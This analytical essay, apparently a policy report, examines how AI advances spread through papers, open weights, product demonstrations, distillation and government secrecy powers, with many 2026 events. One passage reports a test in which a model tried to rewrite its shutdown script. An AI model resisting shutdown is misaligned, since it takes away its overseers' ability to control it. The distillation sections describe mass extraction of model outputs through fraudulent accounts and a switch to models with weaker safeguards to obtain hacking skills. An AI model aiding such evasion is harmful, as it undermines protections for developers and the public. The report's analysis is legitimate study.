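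DeepSeek fixed this by requiring the numbers that control the mixing to be non-negative, with every row and column adding up to one. Mixing then can't enlarge the signals overall. A rival that reads the paper learns that a promising idea fails in large models and how to repair it, without paying for the failed training runs. It might otherwise get this kind of knowledge from a leak at a leading company.

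The report doesn't include the training data, which is a large omission if Patel and Han are right that better data have saved more compute than better recipes. The published weights partly make up for it, because a developer can build on the model directly or train another model on its answers.

Chinese companies continued to release weights throughout 2026. After Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in October, as reported in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Early in December, Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Epoch AI had noticed in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, so the release of a small model doesn't mean that Alibaba will also open its best ones.

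Companies may also start to charge for what they now give away. Dina (2026) reports in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs suggested Chinese developers could charge cloud companies to host their open models. The developers would earn money without making the models secret, since the cloud companies would still have the weights.

The Chinese government could restrict publication more severely. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open releases, and would simplify licences for exporting open-source technology (AsiaOne,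 *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The public consultation closed on 15 November. The draft would leave most open publication alone, but it would give the government rules it could tighten later.

On 3 December, DeepSeek set its own limits on releasing its models, under a policy of deciding separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models available to customers. The comparison will cover the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

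| The new model's level in an area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| At or above it, but below the leading closed models | Risk analysis, tests without safeguards, measures to reduce the risk, approval by an ethics committee |
| At or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the company's danger thresholds |

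Under this policy, DeepSeek can be most open while it is behind. If it caught up with the American leaders in any of the four areas, it would have to meet the policy's strictest condition before publishing. The thresholds rise as other developers advance. Once another developer publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that needed special approval may qualify for release under standard procedures. American progress also raises the level at which the strictest condition applies.

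DeepSeek's policy commits it more firmly to releasing weights than to disclosing methods. According to Cheng (2026), on the Chinese site Ifeng, the company promised to publish a summary document with every general-purpose model but a full technical report only where appropriate. DeepSeek could therefore keep releasing models while explaining less about how it made them.

### Why one country can't close the channel

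Five of the methods on Barnett's list appear in both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They came from Google, Microsoft, a Chinese company, a Scottish university and a German university. DeepSeek V4 also combines work from different sources. Its training procedure, Muon, started with an American researcher, and Moonshot showed that it worked for large models before DeepSeek adopted it.

Open models also come from several countries. The South Korean company LG publishes the weights of K-EXAONE, which *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) used to imitate answers to a Korean survey. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compared its own largest open model with four rival open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its model came first of the five on two tests and second on eight others. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, followers would lose some of the strongest open models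 but would still have others to study.

A small calculation shows why one group's silence has a limited effect. Suppose that n developers are each able to find a certain method, and that each has a chance q of finding and publishing it within a year. If they work independently, then

chance that the method is still unpublished after a year = (1 − q)^n

If ten developers each have a 10% chance of publishing the method, there is a 35% chance that none of them will. If three stop publishing, that rises to only 48%. This calculation assumes that all ten are equally good at research, which favours sceptics of secrecy. If the three were much better than the rest, their decision to stop publishing would matter more, and Epoch AI credited OpenAI and Google with the biggest recent advances.

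A company that stops publishing its methods can still use the ones other companies publish, while its rivals lose access to its new work. For example, a company with ten times DeepSeek's chips could test DeepSeek's new attention design at full scale soon after reading about it. Closed companies don't disclose which methods they use, so outsiders don't know how often this happens.

This arrangement benefits the secretive company only while enough others keep publishing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that commercial pressure had made companies share less, which he called "a shame" but understandable. He listed the retreat from open research among the things slowing AI down. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) contrasted this with what employees of leading companies usually told him, that secrecy changes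 little because people move between companies so quickly.

Hassabis and the employees may both be partly right. Few researchers move from American companies to Chinese ones, so a Chinese developer probably depends more on papers than an American one does. Withholding a paper may therefore delay a Chinese competitor longer than an American one, though no one has measured the difference.

### A free recipe and its price

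The argument for closing this channel is that followers would lose methods they can now copy. DeepSeek and Meta name the papers they relied on, which is good evidence that followers use published methods. The evidence that withholding papers slows them down is much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about their methods since at least 2023, and followers have still stayed within months of them, although the other channels were open throughout that time.

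Critics of secrecy reply that a company that stops publishing loses outside scrutiny, recruits and other people's improvements. The evidence for a loss of scrutiny comes mainly from former DeepMind researchers. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they told the Financial Times that the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Much of the harm falls on customers and the public, since DeepMind already knows the results.

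A company can arrange some outside scrutiny without publishing anything. DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to test one of its models in 2026. The model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's safeguards and in 12% with them. A closed company could give a tester the same access. Publishing the weights also lets researchers the company would never have chosen look for faults.

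ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays accounts of researchers who left DeepMind directly because of its limits on publication. But Anthropic has published little about how to make models more capable and still gains far more people than it loses. A company can evidently attract researchers without letting them publish everything, at least if it offers other things they want.

Other companies do improve published methods, and the inventors can then use the improvements. In 2021 a Chinese company published rotary position embedding, a way for a model to keep track of word order. Two years later Meta published a way to adapt it to much longer texts, which anyone could use, including the inventors. ByteDance benefited similarly when DeepSeek fixed ByteDance's scheme for mixing signals.

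These cases show that the benefit exists, but not how large it is. A secretive company loses outside improvements only to the methods it hides, so it gives up less than its critics suggest. Google would still have access to every published improvement to the transformer if it kept its next comparable idea secret.

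## What a released model gives away: proof that it can be done, and its outputs

A company can stop publishing papers and keep its weights secret, but it still makes its money by letting people use its models. Rivals can learn from every product it sells what can be done, and they can train their own models on the outputs.

### How proof changes a rival's plans

Suppose a company is considering a research project that would cost 3 and pay 10 if it worked. Then

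expected value = 10 × chance of success − 3

At a 20% chance of success, the project has an expected value of −1, so a sensible manager turns it down. At 80%, its expected value is 5. If a competitor shows that the project can work, the manager's estimate may jump from 20% to 80%, even though nobody has leaked a method. The project breaks even at 30%, so a demonstration matters most for ideas that rivals had considered long shots, since a rival that already put the chance at 60% would have gone ahead anyway.

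A demonstration also changes what a failed experiment means. Suppose researchers give even odds that a technique can work at all. They also think that any single attempt has a 60% chance of failing through some mistake, even if the technique is sound. After three failures,

chance that it can work = (0.5 × 0.6³) / (0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5) ≈ 18%

and they will probably drop it. Once someone else has a working version, three failures mean only that they have made mistakes, so they go looking for the mistakes. The German physicists who gave up on graphite never had that kind of news.

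Finally, a product helps rivals narrow their search. If ten approaches seem equally promising and each takes a month to try, a team that tries them in turn needs five and a half months on average to find the right one. If the product's behaviour rules out seven of them, the average falls to two months.

Epoch AI compared the effect to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister ran the first one in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. But Landy had already run 4:02 several times, so he might have broken four minutes that summer even without Bannister's example. The same doubt applies to the examples from AI.

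### AlphaFold 2 and o1

DeepMind showed what AlphaFold 2 could do at a protein-prediction contest in late 2020 and published the full method on 15 July 2021. An academic team published RoseTTAFold, a slightly weaker system, on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half the training compute of AlphaFold 2, on 64 chips over four weeks.

The academics had more to go on than the news that AlphaFold 2 worked. They knew that one network went all the way from sets of related protein sequences to a finished structure, that it used attention, and roughly how it handled shapes in three dimensions. They didn't know the detailed design or how DeepMind had trained it. Their leader, David Baker, had also worked on predicting protein structures for more than 20 years, and his group had come second in the same contest. The demonstration, the hints and the team's experience all contributed,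 but nobody can say how much each mattered. Against a group this experienced, the remaining secrets gave DeepMind only a small lead, of less than eight months and about ten points on the contest's scale.

OpenAI's reasoning models allow a better comparison of competitors' progress before and after a release. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company began developing the idea in earnest in 2021. No competitor released a reasoning model during the ten months or so that OpenAI kept its secret. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had one within a few months of o1's release in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

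Rivals' reasoning models came out close together after September 2024, which suggests that OpenAI's release mattered. If rivals had been working towards such models at a steady pace regardless of OpenAI, one of them might well have released a model in those ten months.

It doesn't show that the proof alone was enough. The press had reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023, and researchers had shown publicly that models solve more problems when told to work step by step. When OpenAI announced o1, it also said it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, a large hint. DeepSeek was already well on its way, having published its simpler form of reinforcement learning in February 2024 and used it to train a model on mathematics. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies knew about the technique all along. If so, the idea can't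 have seemed very far-fetched to people in the field.

Most likely, rivals already had most of the parts of the method, and learned from o1 which ones to combine and that the result would justify using a lot of chips. If so, OpenAI would have gained more by waiting longer to release o1 than by better securing the method, which would have helped little once the product was out.

A company that sees a feature demonstrated still has to build it, which can take months even when the company knows exactly what it wants. The first version of OpenAI's o1 couldn't use tools such as a web browser while it reasoned, but a later model, o3, could. McGrew recalled that everyone involved had wanted this ability while they were training o1, and it still took another six months.

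### Finding the same thing twice

Rivals can make some discoveries independently, without a leak or a demonstration. The best-documented case is GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography. In 1970 James Ellis at GCHQ showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, but he couldn't find a practical method. In 1973 a new recruit, Clifford Cocks, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method the next year.

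GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the general idea in 1976, along with a method much like Williamson's. Three researchers at MIT found Cocks's method in 1977. As far as anyone knows, the secret never leaked, yet GCHQ had the ideas to itself for only two to six years.

The work of Ellis and Cocks is also a small example, within a single organisation, of how it helps to know that something can be done. Cocks already knew that a solution existed and what it had to look like, which had taken Ellis much longer to establish.

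Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas thousands now work on AI. If groups search independently and discoveries come at random,

average wait for the first rediscovery = average time one group would need / number of groups

A problem that would take one group five years would then take the first of ten groups about six months. The group that rediscovers the solution may also keep it secret, and the inventor would then have lost the advantage without knowing it.

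That may have happened with the Chinchilla result, DeepMind's 2022 correction to earlier advice on balancing model size and training data. Shlegeris reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. This is the closest AI parallel to the GCHQ case, but it is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it looks. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several had helped write the 2020 advice that DeepMind corrected. The founders and their former colleagues may have noticed the mistake separately, noticed it together before the founders left OpenAI, or heard about it from someone at DeepMind.

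McGrew described a case in which a researcher took an idea from one company to another, though from outside it would look like independent rediscovery. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, friends asked McGrew whether he had seen it coming. He had, because people at OpenAI had been working on the project before Anthropic's founders left. One of the project's researchers went to Anthropic, and the other stayed and developed OpenAI's version, Operator.

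AI researchers do independently rediscover each other's findings. McGrew remembered recognising things in academic papers that OpenAI had found long before. But he thought that researchers outside the leading companies were probably no longer finding the latest refinements in reasoning, which had stopped being simple ideas that two people could discuss. If he is right, universities and small companies now take longer to rediscover secrets than they used to, but this does little to help a leading company whose main worry is a rival with thousands of chips.

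### What silence gives away

A company might not avoid all this by saying nothing, because a sudden silence can be a clue. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any neutron hitting them. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he found that the Americans who had been publishing on fission had stopped. He concluded that the work had become secret because it was leading to a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

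The silence that Szilard had asked for led Flyorov to infer that work on a bomb was under way. It is hard to know how much harm this did, since Soviet spies had sent Moscow details of the British bomb project months before he wrote. His inference could also help only with deciding whether to try to build a bomb, because it contained nothing about how to build one.

The silence was informative because American physicists had published freely until then. The leading AI companies have published little about their methods since 2023, so a rival would learn almost nothing from one more missing paper on training. A company can therefore hide a breakthrough better if it has always been secretive, or if it keeps releasing ordinary products at the usual rate. If it had released a new model every two months and then stopped, rivals would wonder why.

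### Training on another model's answers

Proof can persuade a rival to start work, but a model's answers can do some of the work for it. In distillation, the follower writes a large number of prompts, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the replies. It then trains its own model (the student) to produce similar text. For each word, training reduces

error = −log(probability that the student gave to the teacher's word)

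Strictly speaking, as Epoch AI points out, this is a loose use of the term. In the original technique the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word:

error = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

where the sum runs over all the words the teacher might have chosen. Suppose that the teacher gives "rose" a 60% chance and "climbed" 35%. The full probabilities teach the student about both at once, while the written answer contains only one of them. A company that distils its own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as most do, can use the full probabilities. A rival who buys access usually gets only the text, and so needs more of it.

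The most valuable text for training a student model is the reasoning that a strong model writes before its final answer, because it shows how to work through a problem as well as the solution. The strong model can also write practice tasks, or grade the student's attempts so that it can improve by trial and error.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic said it linked the traffic to each company by internet addresses and other account data, some of which matched the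 public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Most of the traffic concerned programming, tool use and long autonomous tasks. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A leader that often releases improvements may therefore be passing them to rivals at the same rate.

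In September, Anthropic made further accusations against seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The figures cover different periods, so they can't be read as a ranking.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
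| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu AI | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, had allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own and kept some of them for training.

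The three companies named in February had not replied publicly by the next day, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026). After American officials accused Moonshot in July, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation of the statement, calls it Beijing's first direct response to the charge against Moonshot. In September the ministry called further American allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's report for a state newspaper, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

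The July accusation was more specific than the others. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He did not make that information public. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

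Anthropic's September disclosures support the general charge against Moonshot but don't settle the matter. They describe the campaigns as aimed at Anthropic's Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable they mention was by Zhipu AI. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that at the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. OpenAI has its own records, so its accusation makes the charge somewhat more credible, but both companies compete with Moonshot, and Anthropic has long campaigned for the export controls that it says distillation undermines.

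One kind of evidence comes from analysts rather than the accusers. They have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and used the similarities to draw family trees of the models. On one reading, DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI wasn't sure how much to trust this method, and had also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have learned from DeepSeek's.

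There seems to be good evidence that Chinese companies collected answers from American models on a large scale, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much those answers contributed to the companies' own models. Zhipu AI, for example, allegedly used Claude mostly to clean up data it had already collected.

### How much the answers are worth

Epoch AI based its estimate of a several-fold saving in compute on mixed evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people who compared answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These are savings in training text and model size, which don't convert neatly into savings in compute.

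A fivefold saving would shrink a tenfold gap in compute to a twofold one. At the usual rate of progress, threefold a year, the field's methods take about 18 months to deliver a fivefold gain, and a seven-month lead in methods is worth only a 1.9-fold gain. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a follower may gain more from the leader's answers than from its secret methods. A company that guards its methods while selling unlimited access may therefore be protecting the less valuable of the two.

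Distillation doesn't require much text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into several smaller models. In February, Anthropic attributed only about a fifth as many exchanges to DeepSeek, so that campaign can't have contributed much by this route. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax would have been ample.

DeepSeek's experiment also shows how much performance a student model loses when it is small. The other models in the table are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. R1's total size is larger than the table suggests because it uses only part of its network for each word.

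| Model | Weights in use (billions) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | General mathematics (MATH) | Advanced science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student seems to have kept most of the teacher's ability on the general mathematics test, but it has kept very little on the science test, given that guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25%. The mathematics result alone would suggest that distillation saves an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI similarly noted that distilled models tend to do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

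Anthropic is more worried about how widely the gains spread. It says that in its own experiments, a student model could acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either, because it had picked up the teacher's general reasoning. Anthropic gave no figures, and a student might reason better about everything and still lack facts, so it is hard to tell whether this conflicts with Epoch AI's view.

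Copying answers also can't replace a company's own reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argues that a model needs to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale to reason well across many kinds of task. The follower has to build the practice environments and pay for that training itself. This makes it hard to accept the strongest official claim, which the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made in a joint advisory in September. CyberScoop reported that the advisory called distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. But DeepSeek, for one, keeps publishing new designs and training methods, which a company that relied mainly on copying would have no use for.

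### Selling access without giving away the answers

American companies have tried to keep serving the public while cutting off distillers. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, shares what it finds with other companies and asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. Anthropic also now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, which makes saved conversations less useful for training another model.

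Kratsios argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The figures in Anthropic's two disclosures don't show that happening yet, though they may have risen partly because the company got better at spotting distillation.

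Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, thought the American government could do little about distillation. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China also want American models, and a grey market sells them access at 70 to 90% below the official price. The resellers charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies. The market would exist without the distillers, and they can buy from it as long as it exists.

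One company's defences can also drive copiers to another company's models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu AI tried to extract Fable's hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then used an older Claude model and another American company's best model instead, having judged their safeguards weaker.

If every American company managed to stop others from distilling its models, the followers could still learn from open models. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and train on as many of its answers as their chips can produce, and no company can ban them or hide the model's reasoning. Open models would be weaker than the closed ones by whatever the lag was at the time. Some of their ability may come from distilling American models, in which case they would improve more slowly once that distillation stopped.

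### Keeping the model back

The only sure way to stop rivals from collecting a model's answers is to keep them from using it. The United States came close to trying this in 2026, when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Uren thought the controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped practically everyone from using the models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

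Claude Mythos Preview is a milder example. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected customers, which seems to have protected its answers well. Seven Chinese companies tried to distill the models that Anthropic sold to the public, but Anthropic detected no attempt on Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. A distiller needs hundreds of thousands of exchanges, which would be far more conspicuous among a few approved customers than among millions of ordinary ones. Still, Anthropic could report only what it had noticed, and a group of outsiders had gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced.

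But the limited release did not hide what Mythos could do. Shlegeris noted that Anthropic published test results about a month after its own staff started using the model. Any rival could read that a general-purpose model had become good at hacking, which was reason enough to invest in the same skill. By December, OpenAI had models that could break into a harder test network. It would probably have developed them anyway, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the news about Mythos sped up the work.

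A company can choose how much to reveal, and each step towards secrecy costs it more.

| What the company does | Do rivals learn that it is possible? | Can rivals train on the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the model to everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Sells it, but hides the reasoning and checks identities | Yes | Yes, at greater expense and with poorer material |
| Gives it to selected customers and publishes test results | Yes | Only through those customers or a break-in |
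| Keeps it internal but announces what it achieved | Yes | No |
| Keeps it internal and says nothing | Only from leaks or guesswork | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI took the fourth course in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography but withheld their methods. Only the last course closes both routes, but a company that takes it gives up all income from the model and can't offer investors, recruits or customers a reason to believe it is ahead. News of the model may also leak, as it did when newspapers reported the name of OpenAI's reasoning project long before o1 went on sale.

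Waiting is also risky, because someone else may find the same thing and sell it. The three researchers at MIT patented their version of Cocks's method and founded a company, RSA, based on it. Cocks had to wait 24 years to tell anyone that he had found it first.

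## What a government can lawfully make secret, and the 2026 test over code-breaking

Cocks had to stay silent because he made his discovery as an employee of the British government. To require the same silence of a private AI company, a government would need a law covering the company's own research. The United States has several laws that make technical information secret, but none clearly covers such research. Even so, in 2026 American officials got leading AI companies to pause some research and keep the findings quiet, apparently just by asking.

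### Four powers

The government ordinarily keeps information secret by classifying it. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as cryptology, and officials must expect its release to damage national security. The order covers what a government laboratory discovers and what government testers learn about a company's model, but not a training method that a company's engineers invented with the company's money, however harmful a leak might be. If the company describes the method to an agency, the agency can classify its own copy and analysis, but it has no obvious authority over the company's original.

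The Atomic Energy Act goes much further. Data on the design of nuclear weapons, or on making the material for them, are secret from the moment anyone works them out, even someone who has never dealt with the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule would probably cover a weapon design written by an AI model, but it doesn't extend beyond nuclear subjects.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can freeze a patent application and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention for a year at a time, even if the government has no stake in the invention. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device. The government withdrew it after protests. An AI company can avoid this power by not applying for a patent, and a company that wants to hide a method would rarely apply, since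 a granted patent makes the method public.

Export controls are the most useful of the four against foreign rivals. They can require a licence to send weights or technical documents abroad, and explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But the rules generally exempt published information, so a company that publishes a training method takes it outside the controls. In 1995, when the government still treated strong encryption software as a weapon, MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which anyone could lawfully take abroad and scan.

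| Power | Information it covers | Channels it can slow | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | What the government owns, produces or controls | Leaks by officials, contractors and cleared staff | A company's own research |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons and materials, whoever works out the data | All of them, within that subject | AI methods in general |
| Patent secrecy orders | Inventions in patent applications | Publication by the inventor | Anything the company doesn't try to patent |
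| Export controls | Controlled items and know-how passed to foreigners | Foreign sales, weights sent abroad, what foreign staff learn | Published information and exchanges between Americans |

None of these powers stops a thief directly, though they can add to the penalties. They also do nothing about a rival abroad who finds the same method.

### Contracts, a new statute and free speech

The government could gain the power to classify a company's methods by paying for them, because research done under a government contract can count as produced for the government. Officials could then also require clearances. Aschenbrenner's government project would solve most of the legal problem this way, at least for methods invented after it began.

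Contracts also bind individuals more tightly than general laws can. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still made Snepp hand over the profits because he had broken his agreement. An AI researcher who accepted a clearance would take on similar duties, while a colleague who refused one would remain free to talk but couldn't do the work that required it.

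Congress could instead make some AI methods born secret. Lawmakers would have to define those methods, which is harder than defining a bomb design because the same training method may be used to build a chatbot, a weather model and a hacking tool. The law would also have to comply with the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

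The best-known test of born secrecy came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that this was a prior restraint but thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published its article that autumn.

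No higher court ruled on the case, so both sides can still cite it. The government can use it as a precedent for silencing someone who never held a clearance. But the order lasted only about six months, because it restrained one magazine and another writer had worked out much the same information. The case is also a weak precedent for AI because Warren relied on a specific statute and on a danger he considered extreme.

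Courts later had to decide whether software is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and held that export licensing of its source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. One current legal argument, which extends this reasoning to AI, is that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a government approval system for models could survive a legal challenge if it had proper safeguards. If that is right, the government would have more freedom to restrict weights, which companies can already guard fairly well, than methods, which leak more easily.

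### The unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a way for the government to examine advanced models before release. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to devise classified tests of how well models can hack and to decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

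The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished but would not publish it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still didn't know in mid-October which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

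The framework is formally voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order disclaims any power to impose licences. Just Security, a website on national security law, argued that the administration couldn't have made licensing compulsory without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

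In practice the administration had other ways to apply pressure, and a company that it can cut off from foreign customers has good reason to volunteer. Days after the order, it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, as part of the export control that cut off nearly everyone until the end of June (Brennan Center, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

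The framework can delay the two channels that a product opens: proof that something is possible, and answers to train on. Thirty days is a short delay, because at the usual rate of progress a month's lead in methods is worth only about as much as having 1.1 times the compute. The delay matters more if officials use it to fix a weakness or to persuade the company to hold the model back. The framework doesn't stop a company's researchers from taking a method to a competitor.

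### The code-breaking episode

The NSA's most ambitious attempt at secrecy concerned the models' findings. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the agency and CAISI in the summer of 2026 that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, partly for fear that China might steal the work and build on it.

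Reuters' sources said that all three companies complied, according to the agency's report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei, however, thought it unclear whether everyone had complied. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked the companies to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dated the order to the first days of December, which conflicts with reports of a pause that began in October.

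The secret started to come out on 30 November, when The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on possible breakthroughs. On the same day Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. Outside cryptographers found those papers interesting but no threat to systems in use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) explained that the coincidence added to the confusion because the alarming findings were different and unpublished.

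On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It gave recent discoveries by AI companies as one reason. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA said that the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. The officials didn't say which cryptography was affected. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, endorsed the advice. British officials confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery the next day, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

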